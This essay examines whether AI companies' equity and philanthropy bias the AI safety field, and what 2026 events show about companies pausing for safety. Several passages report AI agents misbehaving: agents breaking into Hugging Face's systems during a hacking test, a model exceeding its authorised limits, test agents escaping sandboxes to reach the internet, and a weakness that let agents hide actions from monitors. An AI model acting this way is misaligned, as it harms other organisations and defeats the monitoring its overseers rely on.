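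A scientist who dislikes the company and owns no shares in it could still lower the risk just enough for the company to go ahead. This is a reason to choose carefully which safety problems to fund, but it isn't evidence of lobbying.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

All seven of Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated that these pledges were worth $37.8 billion at the company's valuation of $380 billion. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which could end up advising some of these donors.) With the same holdings, the pledges would be worth about $200 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion, more than a hundred times what the seven funders expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

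Much of that money may go to other causes or arrive slowly. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts from another writer's estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, then reduces it to account for how much of the wealth its owners can turn into cash, how fast they will give it away, and how much of it they will give to AI safety. Some of the pledges are not legally enforceable, and the shares could still lose most of their value.

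If even a small part of the money arrives, Anthropic shareholders could become the main funders of groups that are supposed to scrutinise the company. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has acknowledged that its employees could become major donors to nonprofits that might review its safety claims. The company's policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but a nonprofit that owns no shares can still hope for a donation from someone who does.

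Critics expect these donors to prefer groups whose work suits the company, such as those that test models or suggest voluntary rules, over groups that want to halt development. *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, adds that donors from one company will probably share many opinions, including a good opinion of the company. The groups that please these donors would grow and the others would stay small, even if no one demanded favourable research. A director who expects a large gift next year might also soften a report this year without outsiders knowing.

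Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, says this already happens. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient might instead have turned the group down because it doubted that public campaigning would work. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing Coefficient's decisions with those of equally knowledgeable funders who have no ties to AI companies, and few such funders exist.

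The founders still have an interest in the share price even if they give the money away. A founder who plans to donate 80 percent of a fortune can do more good, as they see it, if the fortune is larger. Nonprofits that expect to receive the money also gain when the price rises. Philanthropy could therefore give parts of the safety field a stake in Anthropic's commercial success, even if none of the people involved got rich.

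The conduct of some donors and groups weakens these criticisms. Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, yet his priorities as a donor include speed limits for AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. METR told Transformer that it does not accept money from AI companies or their executives, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Anthropic itself has given $20 million to a group that backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. (A company may like some regulation because its smaller rivals would struggle to comply, so this last example is weaker.)

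Other groups have fewer safeguards. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from the large companies. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on donations from the companies' employees. Critics expect these donors to avoid MIRI anyway, because its work implies that companies should stop.

If donors' shareholdings distort the field, as the criticisms suggest, groups that call for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly over the next few years than groups whose work fits the companies' plans. Slower growth would not prove bias, since donors may honestly think that binding limits are impractical. But if the groups calling for limits grew just as fast, the worry would look much weaker.

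### What companies and their employees did in 2026

Several events in 2026 showed how companies behaved when safety conflicted with speed, although more is publicly known about what the companies decided than about what their safety staff advised.

In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if it held back alone, less responsible companies would gain ground.

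Karnofsky led the revision, which made it easier for Anthropic to continue. He had earlier co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety research. He also has a close family interest in Anthropic's success, because he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He has argued for helping companies to "do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". His role in the revision fits the mechanism better than anything else that happened in 2026. But he may have been persuaded by the argument about competitors, which would make sense to someone with no money at stake. Many other people in the safety field criticised the change, so the field as a whole was not pressing for it.

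In July, safety staff and other employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about how fast companies develop the most advanced models. People who cared only about the value of their shares would have had little reason to sign. But signing took little effort, and it could reduce the signers' wealth only if companies acted on the letter. The letter also doesn't show what employees who didn't sign thought. If those with the most shares were the least likely to sign, the letter would be compatible with the worry about equity.

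That month, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It started that run on 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. METR and Redwood Research had published independent reports on the attack two days earlier, but the decision to start the run was OpenAI's, and publishing the reports does not mean they approved it.

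In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The company's own staff had found in tests that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI held the model back despite strong commercial reasons to release it.

That is the best evidence from 2026 that safety research can stop a deployment, though it concerns only one version of one product, and OpenAI was still selling an earlier Astra model. OpenAI also had reasons besides safety to be careful, since another accident so soon after the Hugging Face attack could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. If OpenAI fixes the fault and releases the model later, the tests will have delayed the deployment and made it safer without preventing it.

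OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after blocking internet access and strengthening its defences. During the pause, its test agents found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses and the agents had found no trivial way to get online while evading its monitors.

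OpenAI did pause, but 11 days is a short delay. Even a company that wanted to deploy as fast as possible might accept it, because a model that escapes its developer's control is also bad for business. The pause shows that OpenAI would stop long enough to repair specific faults, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for a year if its safety researchers asked it to.

Anthropic has also delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, as it disclosed in its October filing for a stock market listing, according to The Indian Express.

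### Asking everyone to slow down

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as confirming that the company will do the rest only if its competitors do too. He also thinks the filing understates both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

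A company can sincerely want a collective slowdown and still race. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gains nothing and its rival gains 4. Both companies would rather both slow down than both race, but each gains more by racing whatever the other does. Without an enforceable agreement, both will race.

Amodei's essay and Anthropic's decision to keep competing are therefore consistent with each other, and two motives could explain them equally well. He may care a great deal about safety and see no use in stopping alone, or he may want to look responsible while proposing something he doesn't expect to happen. A leading company could also benefit from an agreed slowdown that made it harder for others to catch up. Seeing whether Anthropic accepted an agreement that required significant sacrifices, if one became available, would help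 to distinguish these explanations.

The same problem limits what the employees' letter can show. It would be more informative to know how often safety staff privately advised against a release, and how often their company listened. Public statements leave out most of this. They also leave out people who objected so strongly that they left. Their departure would make the remaining staff seem more comfortable with the company's plans than the original team had been.

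Even if safety staff agreed on what to do, they would usually need someone else to act. At Anthropic, the founders hold most of the power. Daily Sabah reports that after the company's listing, a majority of the seven founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on important matters through a single special share. An independent trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

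### Looking for faults in someone else's system

The government paid Los Alamos and Livermore to design nuclear weapons. A test ban threatened that work, which is why the director of Sandia reportedly talked about being paid as much for not testing as for testing. An AI safety grant, by contrast, can pay researchers to examine a system that someone else built and report what is wrong with it.

METR and Redwood Research carried out a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. Finding a serious flaw was a good result for METR and Redwood, which had no product to defend, whereas a Livermore designer who found one in a warhead would have been criticising the laboratory's own product.

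Evaluators need someone to keep building AI systems, since a permanent halt would leave them with nothing new to test. But they don't need any particular model to go on sale, and they may get more work if a company holds one back for a year to fix a fault. They therefore have a weaker reason to favour deployment than a weapons laboratory had to favour nuclear tests.

The difference is smaller for safety researchers inside the companies. They often help build the system they examine, and they own part of the business that sells it. An outside group can also become dependent on a company if that company supplies all the models the group studies, much as a drug firm depends on its only candidate drug. The company can then end the group's work by withdrawing access, without commenting on the findings.

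Outside evaluators also have no power to act on what they find. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in live use. When the two groups published their report, they had not verified the fixes, and OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models three weeks earlier.
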